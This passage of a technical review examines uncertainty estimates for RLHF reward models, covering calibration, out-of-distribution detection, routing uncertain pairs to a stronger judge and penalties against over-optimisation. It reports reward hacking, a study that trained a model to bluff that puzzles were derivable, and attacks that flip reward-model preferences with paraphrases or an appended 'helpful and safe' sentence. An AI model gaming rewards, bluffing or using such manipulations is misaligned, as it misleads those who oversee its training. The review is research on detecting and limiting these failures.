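Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared twelve uncertainty methods with their own. Their reward model predicts ratings of single answers, which avoids the unknown shift in rewards learned from comparisons. It estimates several quantiles of the rating, and a conformal step on held-out data sets how many neighbouring quantiles an interval must span. They tested all the methods on three datasets by keeping the half of the answers with the lowest uncertainty and measuring the prediction error on that half. The baseline without an uncertainty estimate kept a random half. These are some of the results for HelpSteer, a set of helpfulness ratings:

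| Method | R² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| Split conformal | 0.378 | 0.544 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.369 | 0.437 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.433 |
| TorchNaut | 0.527 | 0.499 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.543 | 0.387 |

R² is the share of the variation in the true ratings that the predictions explain. Pan and colleagues' method had the best result on every measure and dataset. The other methods rank differently on squared error and R². Dropout has a lower squared error than TorchNaut, a method that models the whole distribution of ratings, but a much lower R².

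The variance of the true ratings explains this. R² equals 1 minus the squared error divided by that variance, so the variance among the kept answers must be about 0.69 for dropout, 1.05 for TorchNaut and 0.95 for a random half. Dropout kept answers whose ratings vary little, which even a poor model can predict easily. The effect is larger on UltraFeedback, where the variance was about 3.4 in the random half and 1.3 in the half that the deep ensemble kept. Much of the apparent gain from withholding uncertain cases can therefore come from keeping cases with similar ratings.

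The split conformal result raises another doubt. The basic form of split conformal prediction gives every interval the same width, so it can't identify the more reliable half. If Pan and colleagues used that form, its lower error relative to the random half must come from a better predictor or from chance. The comparison doesn't separate these effects from better uncertainty estimates. It also includes no results from training a policy, although Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that their method reduces reward hacking.

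Paplhám and colleagues tested whether the usual tests of epistemic uncertainty agree with one another. They compared fourteen methods, including last-layer Laplace, SNGP and deep ensembles, on images that many people had labelled. Repeated labels make it possible to measure regret, the part of a model's expected error that the best possible predictor would avoid. Raters in the condolence-message example split 77 to 23. A model that predicts 0.77 has an expected squared error of 0.177, but its regret is zero because no prediction could do better. If it predicts 0.95, the expected error is 0.209 and the regret is 0.032.

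They then ranked the methods by how well their uncertainty identified high-regret cases, and compared this ranking with the rankings from three common tests. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. For APPA-REAL, a set of faces with several guesses of each person's age, the methods used a head on a frozen network.

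| Ranking compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding uncertain cases | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Detecting out-of-distribution images (similar / very different) | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Regret, with another random seed | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The regret ranking was stable between seeds, so noise doesn't explain the low correlations. Here, a method's success in active learning barely predicts whether it can identify a model's errors. On a group of real-world image datasets, even labelling the images with the highest true regret worked only about as well as labelling images at random, or worse. A label is useful if it improves predictions on many other cases, but a case with high regret may be unlike any other. This weakens one argument for the first view, since much of that view's evidence on language models comes from active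 learning.

Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for withholding uncertain cases is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, while the best score for avoiding regret is epistemic uncertainty alone. Withholding and regret still ranked the methods nearly the same way on these images, but only because the two quantities mostly rose and fell together. When they trained networks on the full distribution of labels instead of one label per image, more of the remaining error was real disagreement among the labels, and the two rankings could differ. On one set of tree photographs, the correlation between the rankings fell to 0.25.

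Human preferences between two good answers probably resemble that case, because raters often disagree about them. A method could then score well when uncertain pairs are withheld just by recognising pairs that divide raters, even if it can't recognise pairs that the reward model never learned to judge. *RewardUQ*'s ranking score has the same limitation, because it counts confident errors without distinguishing their causes. To measure regret on preferences, researchers would need many ratings of each pair. Even with fifty ratings, an evenly split vote has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

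## Whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often test epistemic uncertainty by its AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, as in the SNGP experiments. A high AUROC on this test does not show that uncertainty is higher on the inputs the model gets wrong, or that stated confidence still matches how often the model is right.

Suppose a reward model trained on English answers is right on 70% of French pairs and assigns them all the same uncertainty, higher than that of any English pair. This uncertainty detects French with an AUROC of 1, but it can't separate the correct French verdicts from the wrong ones. If the model assigns each French verdict a confidence of 0.9, it is also overconfident by 20 percentage points.

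Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither high uncertainty nor a distant embedding is the same as being out-of-distribution (OOD), and that larger models and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't remove the mismatch. For example, an ambiguous but ordinary input can produce high uncertainty. Results on images support this distinction. In *probly* (2026), deep ensembles clearly beat a single ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar photographs, but had no clear lead at withholding uncertain predictions. Paplhám and colleagues similarly found that a method's success at OOD detection was a poor guide to how well it identified a model's avoidable errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that OOD detection results also depend on which unfamiliar data researchers choose.

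### Distance from the training embeddings

A direct way to measure familiarity is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ),

where μ is the mean of the training embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix. In a direction where the training embeddings have a standard deviation of 10, a deviation of 10 adds 1 to D. Where their standard deviation is 0.1, the same deviation adds 10,000. Engineers invert Σ once, which takes little compute compared with training. According to *TrustMix* (2026), averaging the distance over several layers of a deep network detects OOD inputs better than using the last layer alone.

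The variance of a Bayesian linear head is close to an uncentred version of this distance. AdvPO's matrix M, for example, is λI plus the sum of zzᵀ over the N training embeddings, and that sum equals N(Σ + μμᵀ). If λ is small enough to ignore,

zᵀM⁻¹z ≈ (1/N) · zᵀ(Σ + μμᵀ)⁻¹z.

This measures distance from the origin instead of from μ. Appending a constant 1 to every embedding gives the head an intercept and makes the expression exactly (1 + D(z))/N, again ignoring λ.

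A head fitted to preferences uses the difference d between two embeddings. When every pair appears in both orders, these differences average to zero, so no centring is needed. With N comparisons of equal weight w, and Σ_d for the covariance of the differences, the variance of the margin is approximately

s² ≈ dᵀΣ_d⁻¹d / (Nw).

In the two-axis example, the difference (1, 0) has a distance of 1 and Nw is about 99, which gives the earlier standard deviation of 0.1. The training differences don't vary along the second axis, so Σ_d has no inverse until engineers add a small number to its diagonal. The prior λ has the same effect in the Laplace approximation.

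Dividing by Nw doesn't change the order of the pairs, so with equal weights and a weak prior, a Laplace approximation on the head ranks pairs by unfamiliarity in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance between embedding differences. The approximation also adds a scale, because s, unlike D, shrinks as comparisons accumulate. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recommends reading such distances as signals of familiarity rather than as confidence in a particular response.

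*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) was an early application of the distance to language models. It measured how far requests lay from a set of ordinary requests for help, to detect harmful ones. A relative version did better at every layer and model size tested. Relative versions subtract a background distance, such as the distance from general web text, so that rare wording alone doesn't make a request look suspicious. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) later measured the distance inside a reward model, for answers from policies trained against that model.

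Some good results for Mahalanobis detectors come from an advantage that the other methods lacked. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), a Mahalanobis detector was the best at recognising corrupted photographs, probably because it was the only method trained on corruptions of the same severity.

The distance also has an upper limit if the embeddings' lengths do. Many language models normalise the last layer's vectors, which keeps their lengths within a narrow range. If no embedding is longer than R, the variance zᵀH⁻¹z can't exceed R²/λ, however unfamiliar the text, and D can't exceed (R + ‖μ‖)² divided by the smallest variance of the training embeddings in any direction. If all embeddings had 4,096 entries and a length of 64, and the training embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, then μ would be zero, Σ would be the identity matrix, and every text would have a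 distance of exactly 4,096, familiar or not. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so the distance is still informative, but only about the embedding's direction.

Discarding the length of an embedding can help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance often rises with embedding length, so unfamiliar inputs with short embeddings look familiar. Normalising the embeddings first made these inputs detectable.

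Normalisation can't help when feature collapse has given a strange text a familiar embedding, because the distance is then small too.

### Reward models on translated and garbled text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, made an early study of reward models under such shifts. They took an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a set of human comparisons between English summaries. Then they translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages:

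| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers did much more damage than translating the prompts. Accuracy fell by almost seven points when the answers were translated. If overconfidence accounts for the whole ECE, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, and it fell only from about 87% to 86%.

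LeVine and colleagues suggest that the network learned many languages in pretraining and gives a French summary an embedding close to that of its English equivalent. If so, translated text is unfamiliar input with a fairly familiar embedding. This similarity lets a model trained on English preferences judge French at all, but it also keeps the head from detecting that the text is of a kind on which the model makes more mistakes.

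To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. With light damage to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration worsened. With heavy damage, confidence dropped too, and calibration became better than on undamaged text. This improvement is only weakly reassuring, because probabilities near 0.5 keep the ECE low by default. They also warn that the original human preference may no longer hold when the text is mostly nonsense. The greater danger in this experiment is therefore slightly unfamiliar text, where the model is wrong more often but almost as confident.

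They also tried to detect the shifts from the two rewards alone, because developers often don't have a reward model's training data. Their energy score is

S = −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)),

which is high when both rewards are low. It distinguished translated answers from English ones with an AUROC of 0.73, and translated prompts with only 0.63. The score has a basic weakness for models trained on comparisons, because it changes with the shift in rewards that such training leaves undetermined. A bad answer of a familiar kind can also look unfamiliar to this score, while an answer that a policy has optimised for high reward will look familiar.

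Newer tests separate kinds of shift more carefully. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) distinguishes changes of wording, such as paraphrase or translation, from changes of subject. The same test set can represent either kind, depending on the reward model's training data. Mathematics is a new subject for a model trained on chat, and vice versa. Tests of uncertainty have mostly used changes of subject. For example, *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compares ordinary chat with five specialised datasets. A method that passes these tests may still miss subtler changes of wording.

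### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

The most detailed evidence on reward models comes from *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues. They trained their 8-billion-parameter pairwise SNGP model on 6,766 human comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference. They treated RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and RM-Bench (11,943 pairs) as out-of-distribution. In many of the RM-Bench pairs, style favours the worse answer.

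The model's uncertainty u was higher on average on the unfamiliar pairs in RewardBench and RM-Bench than on HelpSteer2 pairs. Accuracy fell as u rose, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench. These p-values are so small partly because the benchmarks are large. RM-Bench also draws nine comparisons from each prompt, so its pairs aren't independent.

The rise was small compared with what the method allows. With the paper's settings, a pair whose features were orthogonal to those of every training pair would have a u of about 100, but only about 2% of the benchmark pairs exceeded 1.45. Perhaps the network gives most benchmark pairs embeddings similar to those of the training pairs. The amount of training data may also have kept u low, because there were more training pairs than the 4,096 random features, and van Amersfoort and colleagues showed that a head of this kind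 becomes certain everywhere when it has enough data. u is useful here for ranking pairs, but its absolute size is a poor measure of how far a pair is from the training data.

Xu and colleagues used the ranking to decide which pairs to send to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before its verdict. As a comparison, they sent the same number of pairs chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy of the combined system:

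| Benchmark | Pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

On its own, the SNGP model was right on 87.3% of RewardBench and 68.0% of RM-Bench, while the judge, DeepSeek-R1, was right on 92.3% and 88.1%. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs achieved 38% of the improvement from sending every pair. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs on average, but choosing pairs by uncertainty still reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while choosing them at random took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

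These gains don't require u to identify individual mistakes. On RM-Bench, the judge's advantage was 36 percentage points in mathematics and 34 in code, but less than one point in safety, so a rule that recognised mathematics and code pairs and sent them all to the judge would also do well. Random choice is also a weak baseline. The simplest alternative, sending the pairs with the smallest margins, needs no uncertainty model, but the paper doesn't test it. Xu and colleagues leave comparisons with other uncertainty estimates to future work, so the experiment supports routing by uncertainty in general more than it supports SNGP.

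Results on the hardest RM-Bench pairs also give some support to the sceptics of the fourth view. The SNGP model was right on only 44.9% of these pairs, which is worse than guessing, so misleading style often led it to choose the wrong answer. With 44.1% of all pairs sent to the judge, routing by uncertainty gained 94% of the available improvement on the easy pairs but only 60% on the hard ones. Some of this difference arises because the hard pairs contain far more errors and only a limited number of pairs can be sent to the judge. But the model's uncertainty was also below the threshold for many errors that the judge would have corrected.

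Xu and colleagues then trained policies with this system, using about 19,500 prompts and four answers to each. They scored the policies on three benchmarks where a stronger language model grades the answers. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 report how often an answer beats one from a version of GPT-4 (AlpacaEval with a correction for length), and MT-Bench gives marks out of ten. The table leaves out a middle threshold, at which about 9% of pairs went to the judge:

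| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain, 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Random, 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Uncertain, 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random, 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Routing by uncertainty did better than random routing in most comparisons, but by a smaller margin than on the fixed benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, it gained 0.8 and 1.7 points over no routing, which is within the benchmark's 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 points. On MT-Bench, routing the smaller share of uncertain pairs brought no gain, and routing random pairs did slightly better.

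One reason may be that the policy's answers resembled the reward model's training data. At an uncertainty threshold of 1.30, over 40% of benchmark pairs went to the judge, compared with only 9% of the pairs that the policy wrote. Either the reward model made fewer errors on the policy's pairs, or its uncertainty estimate missed more of the errors it made.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence about frozen networks, because Xu and colleagues updated all the network's weights along with the head. However, u was informative even though spectral normalisation probably contributed little, since it covered only the last transformer block, according to the paper's appendix. This is mildly encouraging for engineers who want to fit a similar head to a frozen network.

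### Rewordings that reverse a preference

Small changes in wording are a harder test than a new subject. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for rewordings that keep the meaning of two answers but reverse the reward model's preference. The search starts from a pair that the model ranks correctly, uses gradients to find the words that affect each reward most, has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms or similar phrases, and repeats until the preference flips. A second attack appends a warning to the better answer and a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one.

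They then tested whether a small neural network could distinguish altered pairs from the originals using the frozen reward model's activations. They averaged the layer 12 activations over each answer's tokens and gave the network the absolute difference between the two averages. On a harmlessness dataset, the network's AUROC across the four reward models was 0.54 to 0.59 for paraphrases, little better than chance, and 0.79 to 0.88 for appended sentences.

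Replacing the raw activations with features from a sparse autoencoder raised the AUROC for paraphrases to between 0.98 and 0.99. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers (the features), most of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. On a second dataset, about truthfulness, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.94 with raw activations and 0.85 to almost 1 with sparse features.

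Since the autoencoder computes its features from the activations, the information must already have been in the frozen network. The paper concludes that raw activations mix stable and unstable features. Averaging may also matter. The autoencoder transforms each token's vector before averaging, so a feature active on only one or two words can remain clear, whereas averaging the raw vectors can hide it. Engineers who use only one summary vector per answer may therefore lose information that a frozen network contains.

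The researchers trained each detector on labelled examples of the attack it had to recognise, so the results support learning confidence from labelled mistakes. They don't show that uncertainty would rise on such pairs without labels. A Mahalanobis distance on the same raw averages would probably miss most of the paraphrases, since even a detector trained on labelled paraphrases could barely find them. The high figures also need caution because the main comparison is between original pairs and reworded pairs that reversed a preference, so a detector could succeed partly by recognising GPT-4o's style. GPT-4o paraphrases that left the preference unchanged would be a useful control.

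### A fixed probe on a changing model

So far the inputs have changed while the network stayed the same. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) instead kept the inputs the same and changed the network. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, each of which asks whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. To study when training teaches a model to bluff, they gave it a fixed reward for answering "derivable" without a proof. In ten runs on the easier puzzles, the model came to call at least 80% of the underivable goals derivable.

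Before this training, they had fitted a linear probe to the model's activations at the end of the puzzle, to predict whether the goal was derivable. The probe was 99% accurate. They then applied it unchanged to the trained models, with positive scores meaning "derivable":

| Trained models | Average score, underivable | AUROC | Result with the old cut-off of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest at the end | −18 to −9 | 0.99–1.00 | 91–99.6% of all puzzles right |
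| Collapsed into bluffing | +2 to +13 | 0.92–0.99 | 55–98% of underivable puzzles wrong |

In the collapsed runs, derivable puzzles had average scores between +22 and +27. The scores of underivable puzzles had risen above the cut-off but mostly remained below those of derivable ones, so a higher cut-off would have restored most of the probe's accuracy. On harder puzzles, where the probe began with 90% accuracy, its AUROC in six collapsed runs was between 0.895 and 0.953.

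A frozen reward model doesn't change in this way, but the policy it scores does, and so do LLM judges when developers update them. The experiment's target was also unusually well defined, because each puzzle has a definite answer and the two kinds of puzzle differ by a single atom in one rule. A probe that predicts whether a judge's verdict is right may have no such stable direction to use.

### Why discrimination can outlive calibration

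A linear probe computes the score wᵀz + b. If a change in the inputs or the network moves every embedding by the same vector δ, every score changes by wᵀδ. The ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but the cut-off and the probabilities are now wrong. If wᵀδ = 3, for example, a probability of 0.27 becomes 0.88.

Some embeddings can shift more than others. Suppose the scores of two classes have normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means are four standard deviations apart. The AUROC is 0.998, and a cut-off halfway between the means misclassifies 2.3% of each class. If both classes move up by four standard deviations, the AUROC is still 0.998, but the same cut-off misclassifies 97.7% of the lower class. If only the lower class moves up, by two standard deviations, the cut-off misclassifies half of it, but the AUROC falls only to 0.92. Discrimination depends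 on the gap between the classes relative to their spread, while calibration also depends on the actual values of the scores.

A change in how common the classes are has a similar effect. Let π be the share of unsafe texts when engineers calibrated a safety classifier, and π′ the share in deployment. If unsafe texts are otherwise the same as before, and so are safe ones, Bayes' rule gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(π′/(1 − π′)) − log(π/(1 − π)).

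*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this shift as the correct fix. If the share of unsafe texts falls from 50% to 5%, the shift is −2.94 in log-odds, and a text rated 90% likely to be unsafe has only a 32% chance of being unsafe. The ranking of texts doesn't change. The same argument applies to a judge's verdicts when the judge is right more or less often than before. This is consistent with the results in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, where the probes were underconfident on the easy pairs of RewardBench.

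Probes that predict whether a judge will change its verdict when the answers swap places show a milder form of this. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, four judges changed between 32% and 50% of their verdicts on JudgeBench, where the researchers trained the probes, but only 17% to 38% on MT-Bench. The probes ranked cases about as well on the new benchmark, with AUROC between 0.62 and 0.85 on JudgeBench and between 0.69 and 0.85 on MT-Bench. But for three of the four judges, the probes' Brier scores on MT-Bench were at most 0.007 better than the score from always predicting the judge's true rate of change there, perhaps partly because the probabilities still reflected the higher rate on JudgeBench.

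Discrimination can also fail, and shifting the cut-off cannot repair it. A new source may contain a kind of mistake that was absent from the probe's training data, or the feature the probe relies on may stop being related to errors. Srey and colleagues found that probes on embeddings lost much of their advantage when the type of task changed.

When only the threshold has failed, refitting it on newly labelled examples fixes the problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold meant to keep a language model's error rate below 10% on the questions it answered. With a new prompt that made the model reason step by step, the error rate under that threshold was 20.3%. Refitting the threshold on examples with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%. When the prompt was only made more formal, the original threshold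 still met the target, with an error rate of 7.8%.

Good calibration on familiar data doesn't indicate which methods will need repair on unfamiliar data. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one method had a low calibration error when the test data resembled the calibration data, but did worse than raw token probabilities when the researchers applied it to new mathematics datasets. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of confidence in LLM judges had not tested whether a score map fitted on one task works on another.

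Calibration can also hold under distribution shift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge once, on answers from four language models, and then used its probabilities as rewards to train a fifth. Throughout the 100 training steps, the average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, measured with an answer key that was not given to the judge. The run was short and the policy was small (1.7 billion parameters).

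The answer key made this result visible. Without one, engineers can see that scores have risen but not why. In Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed runs, the probe's higher scores could, without the key, equally have meant that more of the puzzles were derivable.

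## Whether uncertainty flags over-optimisation

Studies of uncertainty in policy training make two separate claims, that uncertainty rises when the proxy reward diverges from the gold reward, and that a policy trained to avoid uncertain answers ends with a higher gold reward. The second can be true without the first. Over-optimisation grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, so any penalty that slows this movement may raise the final gold reward, even if the penalty is unrelated to the reward model's mistakes.

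The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning shows how large this effect can be. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold reward is about 3.1 when the square root of the KL divergence is 10, and about 0.9 when it is 25. Suppose an ordinary run ends at 25, while a run with some penalty ends at 10 after the same number of steps. The penalised policy has a much higher gold reward, but the developer could have got the same reward by stopping the ordinary run at 10. A fair test compares the penalised run's gold reward with the ordinary run's, either at equal KL divergence or at the ordinary run's best point.

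Many quantities rise during training, including the step count, so an uncertainty measure can rise along with the gap between the two rewards without containing any information about the reward model's errors. To work as an alarm, the measure has to stay low while the rewards still agree. To help filter answers, it also has to be higher for overrated answers than for other answers from the same policy.

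### AdvPO's test with a known gold reward

Zhang and colleagues tested the first claim with a synthetic gold reward on two datasets, Anthropic HH (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). A 13-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the comparisons, and the researchers flipped 30% of the labels at random. The proxy reward model and the policy each had 7 billion parameters. The proxy agreed with 69% of the validation labels on HH and 76% on TL;DR. To provoke severe over-optimisation, they trained the policy for 1,500 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and no KL penalty.

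On both datasets, the uncertainty computed from the proxy's embeddings rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, chosen to need about as much memory as the single proxy, followed the gap less closely. On TL;DR its uncertainty did not rise steadily with the gap, and adding two more members did not help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models of this size learned the preferences less well. They claim an advantage only over the 3-billion-parameter ensemble, and included an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models for completeness. The result favours embeddings for a given amount of memory, but doesn't show that they beat ensembles of models as good as the proxy.

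On TL;DR, the Gaussian process gave a false alarm. Its uncertainty increased greatly between steps 100 and 500, while proxy and gold reward still agreed. The embedding-based measure stayed low in that period, so it was not just following the step count. This is encouraging, but it comes from one training run on one dataset.

### A worst case shared by all answers

AdvPO, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this measure, looks for the head that would be worst for the current policy. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's answers minus the average embedding of some reference answers. With a linear head θ, the policy's average reward exceeds the references' by θᵀg. AdvPO takes the lowest value of θᵀg among all heads within distance b of the trained head θ̂, where M measures the distance as before:

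lowest value = θ̂ᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

This result follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the head that attains it is θ̂ − bM⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g). AdvPO trains the policy on the rewards from that head, minus the usual KL penalty. An answer loses reward if its embedding points in the direction the policy as a whole has moved, and gains reward if it points the other way.

Earlier methods penalise each answer for its own uncertainty, while AdvPO penalises the uncertainty of the average difference between the answers and their references. Suppose M is diag(100, 1), b is 1, and two answers differ from their references by (0, 3) and (0, −3). The earlier methods subtract 3 from each answer's reward. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because the average difference is zero. A head that overrates the first answer by 3 must underrate the second by 3, so the errors cancel. If both answers differ by (0, 3), the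 two approaches subtract the same amount. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's penalty is never larger, since the length of an average vector can't exceed the average length of the vectors.

They see this as an advantage because an overly pessimistic penalty also discourages good changes. But this again assumes that all the error is in the head. If the lower layers represent both answers badly, the reward model can overrate both, and AdvPO would cancel two penalties that it should add.

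### AdvPO on human preferences

In a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model on human labels. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts, reading each pair in both orders. Where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table shows how often AdvPO's answer won and lost against each alternative, with ties making up the rest:

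| Opponent | HH: win / loss | TL;DR: win / loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| PPO, embedding-based penalty on each answer | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| PPO, penalty from three 3B models | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| PPO, penalty from five LoRA adapters | 65.5% / 19.0% | 84% / 16% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

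AdvPO won every comparison, but its use of uncertainty may not be the only reason. It also pulls the policy's average embedding towards that of reference answers from the preference data. These answers were of high quality on TL;DR, and AdvPO did far worse on that dataset without them. The second row can't control for this effect, although it was meant to. It subtracts the reference answer's reward from PPO's reward, but the reference answer's reward is constant for each prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best.

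The embedding-based penalty on each answer gives cleaner evidence because it needs no references. It beat PPO by 33.5% to 27.0% on HH and by 50% to 30% on TL;DR. With so few prompts, the standard errors of these differences are about 5.5 and 9 percentage points, so only the TL;DR result is clearly more than chance.

The choice of checkpoint also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, which may already exploit the reward model. For AdvPO, they kept a checkpoint with high reward and no continuing rise in uncertainty. This is in effect early stopping guided by uncertainty, which could be useful in its own right, but the right comparison would have been PPO with the same stopping rule.

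They also did not compare these policies at equal KL divergence. In the synthetic test, they report that AdvPO stayed at a small divergence with a high gold reward, while PPO's gold reward fell. Neither run had a KL penalty, so almost any constraint on the policy would have helped. They also found that the uncertainty of the policy's answers stayed level under AdvPO but rose under PPO. A penalty on uncertainty should have this effect whether or not the answers the policy still gives deserve their scores.

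### Would a small change in the head reverse the update?

Ono and colleagues tested AdvPO independently and compared it with their own method, SignCert-PO. They object that AdvPO's shared worst case ignores how secure each answer's ranking is. Many training algorithms make an answer more probable if its reward is above the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, and less probable if it is below. If the reward model puts an answer on the wrong side of that average, training changes the answer's probability in the wrong direction.

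With A for an answer's reward minus the group average and d for its embedding minus the average embedding, the smallest head change that reverses the sign is Δ = |A|/‖d‖, as before. SignCert-PO multiplies A by

1 − ε/Δ,

which gives the worst value of A among all heads within ε of the trained one. Instead of fixing ε, Ono and colleagues set it in each batch so that a chosen share of answers, such as 40%, has Δ below ε. Those answers get a negative weight, so the policy moves in the opposite direction from the one the reward model recommends. The chosen share is the same when the reward model is reliable as when it isn't.

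The last-layer Laplace approximation gives a closely related quantity. Under its posterior, A is Gaussian with standard deviation s = √(dᵀH⁻¹d), and the probability that a randomly drawn head reverses the sign is Φ(−|A|/s). The ratio |A|/s equals Δ when the size of a change in the head is measured using H. Averaging over the posterior returns the original A, so a Bayesian head changes this kind of training only if engineers add a rule that penalises uncertainty.

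In the two-axis example, with θ = (2, 0) and H = diag(100, 1), take two answers whose embeddings differ from their group averages by (1, 0) and (1, 3). Both have A = 2. The first has Δ = 2 and a probability of reversal of almost zero, while the second has Δ = 0.63 and a probability of 25%, so the two methods agree that the second is less certain. Suppose instead that the training data had also covered the second axis thoroughly and shown it to be irrelevant, so that H = diag(100, 100). The second answer's Laplace probability of reversal then falls to almost zero, but its Δ remains 0.63 because Δ doesn't use the training data.

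Since A = θᵀd, Δ equals the norm of θ times the absolute cosine of the angle between θ and d. It is largest when the answer's difference from its group is parallel to θ, the head's weight vector. If labels from hurried raters trained the head to reward length, an answer that differs from the others only in length gets the largest possible Δ. SignCert-PO would treat this error as more reliable than any correct judgement that involved other features.

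### SignCert-PO at equal KL divergence

The experiments used a gold reward model to label the proxy's training comparisons and to grade the final policies. It was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The policies learned to summarise posts (TL;DR) or follow general instructions (AlpacaFarm). The table shows how often the gold model preferred their answers to human-written ones:

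| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
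| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

AdvPO did much better than ordinary training with the smallest policy, about the same with one of the largest, and worse with Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR. SignCert-PO did better than ordinary training in five of the six settings, with the largest gains where ordinary training went most wrong. The ensemble penalty made results worse in every TL;DR setting, although its three reward models were smaller than the single proxy. Several figures come from a single run, and Ono and colleagues chose every method's hyperparameters by the gold win rate. This favours methods with an extra hyperparameter to tune, and a developer without a gold reward couldn't do it.

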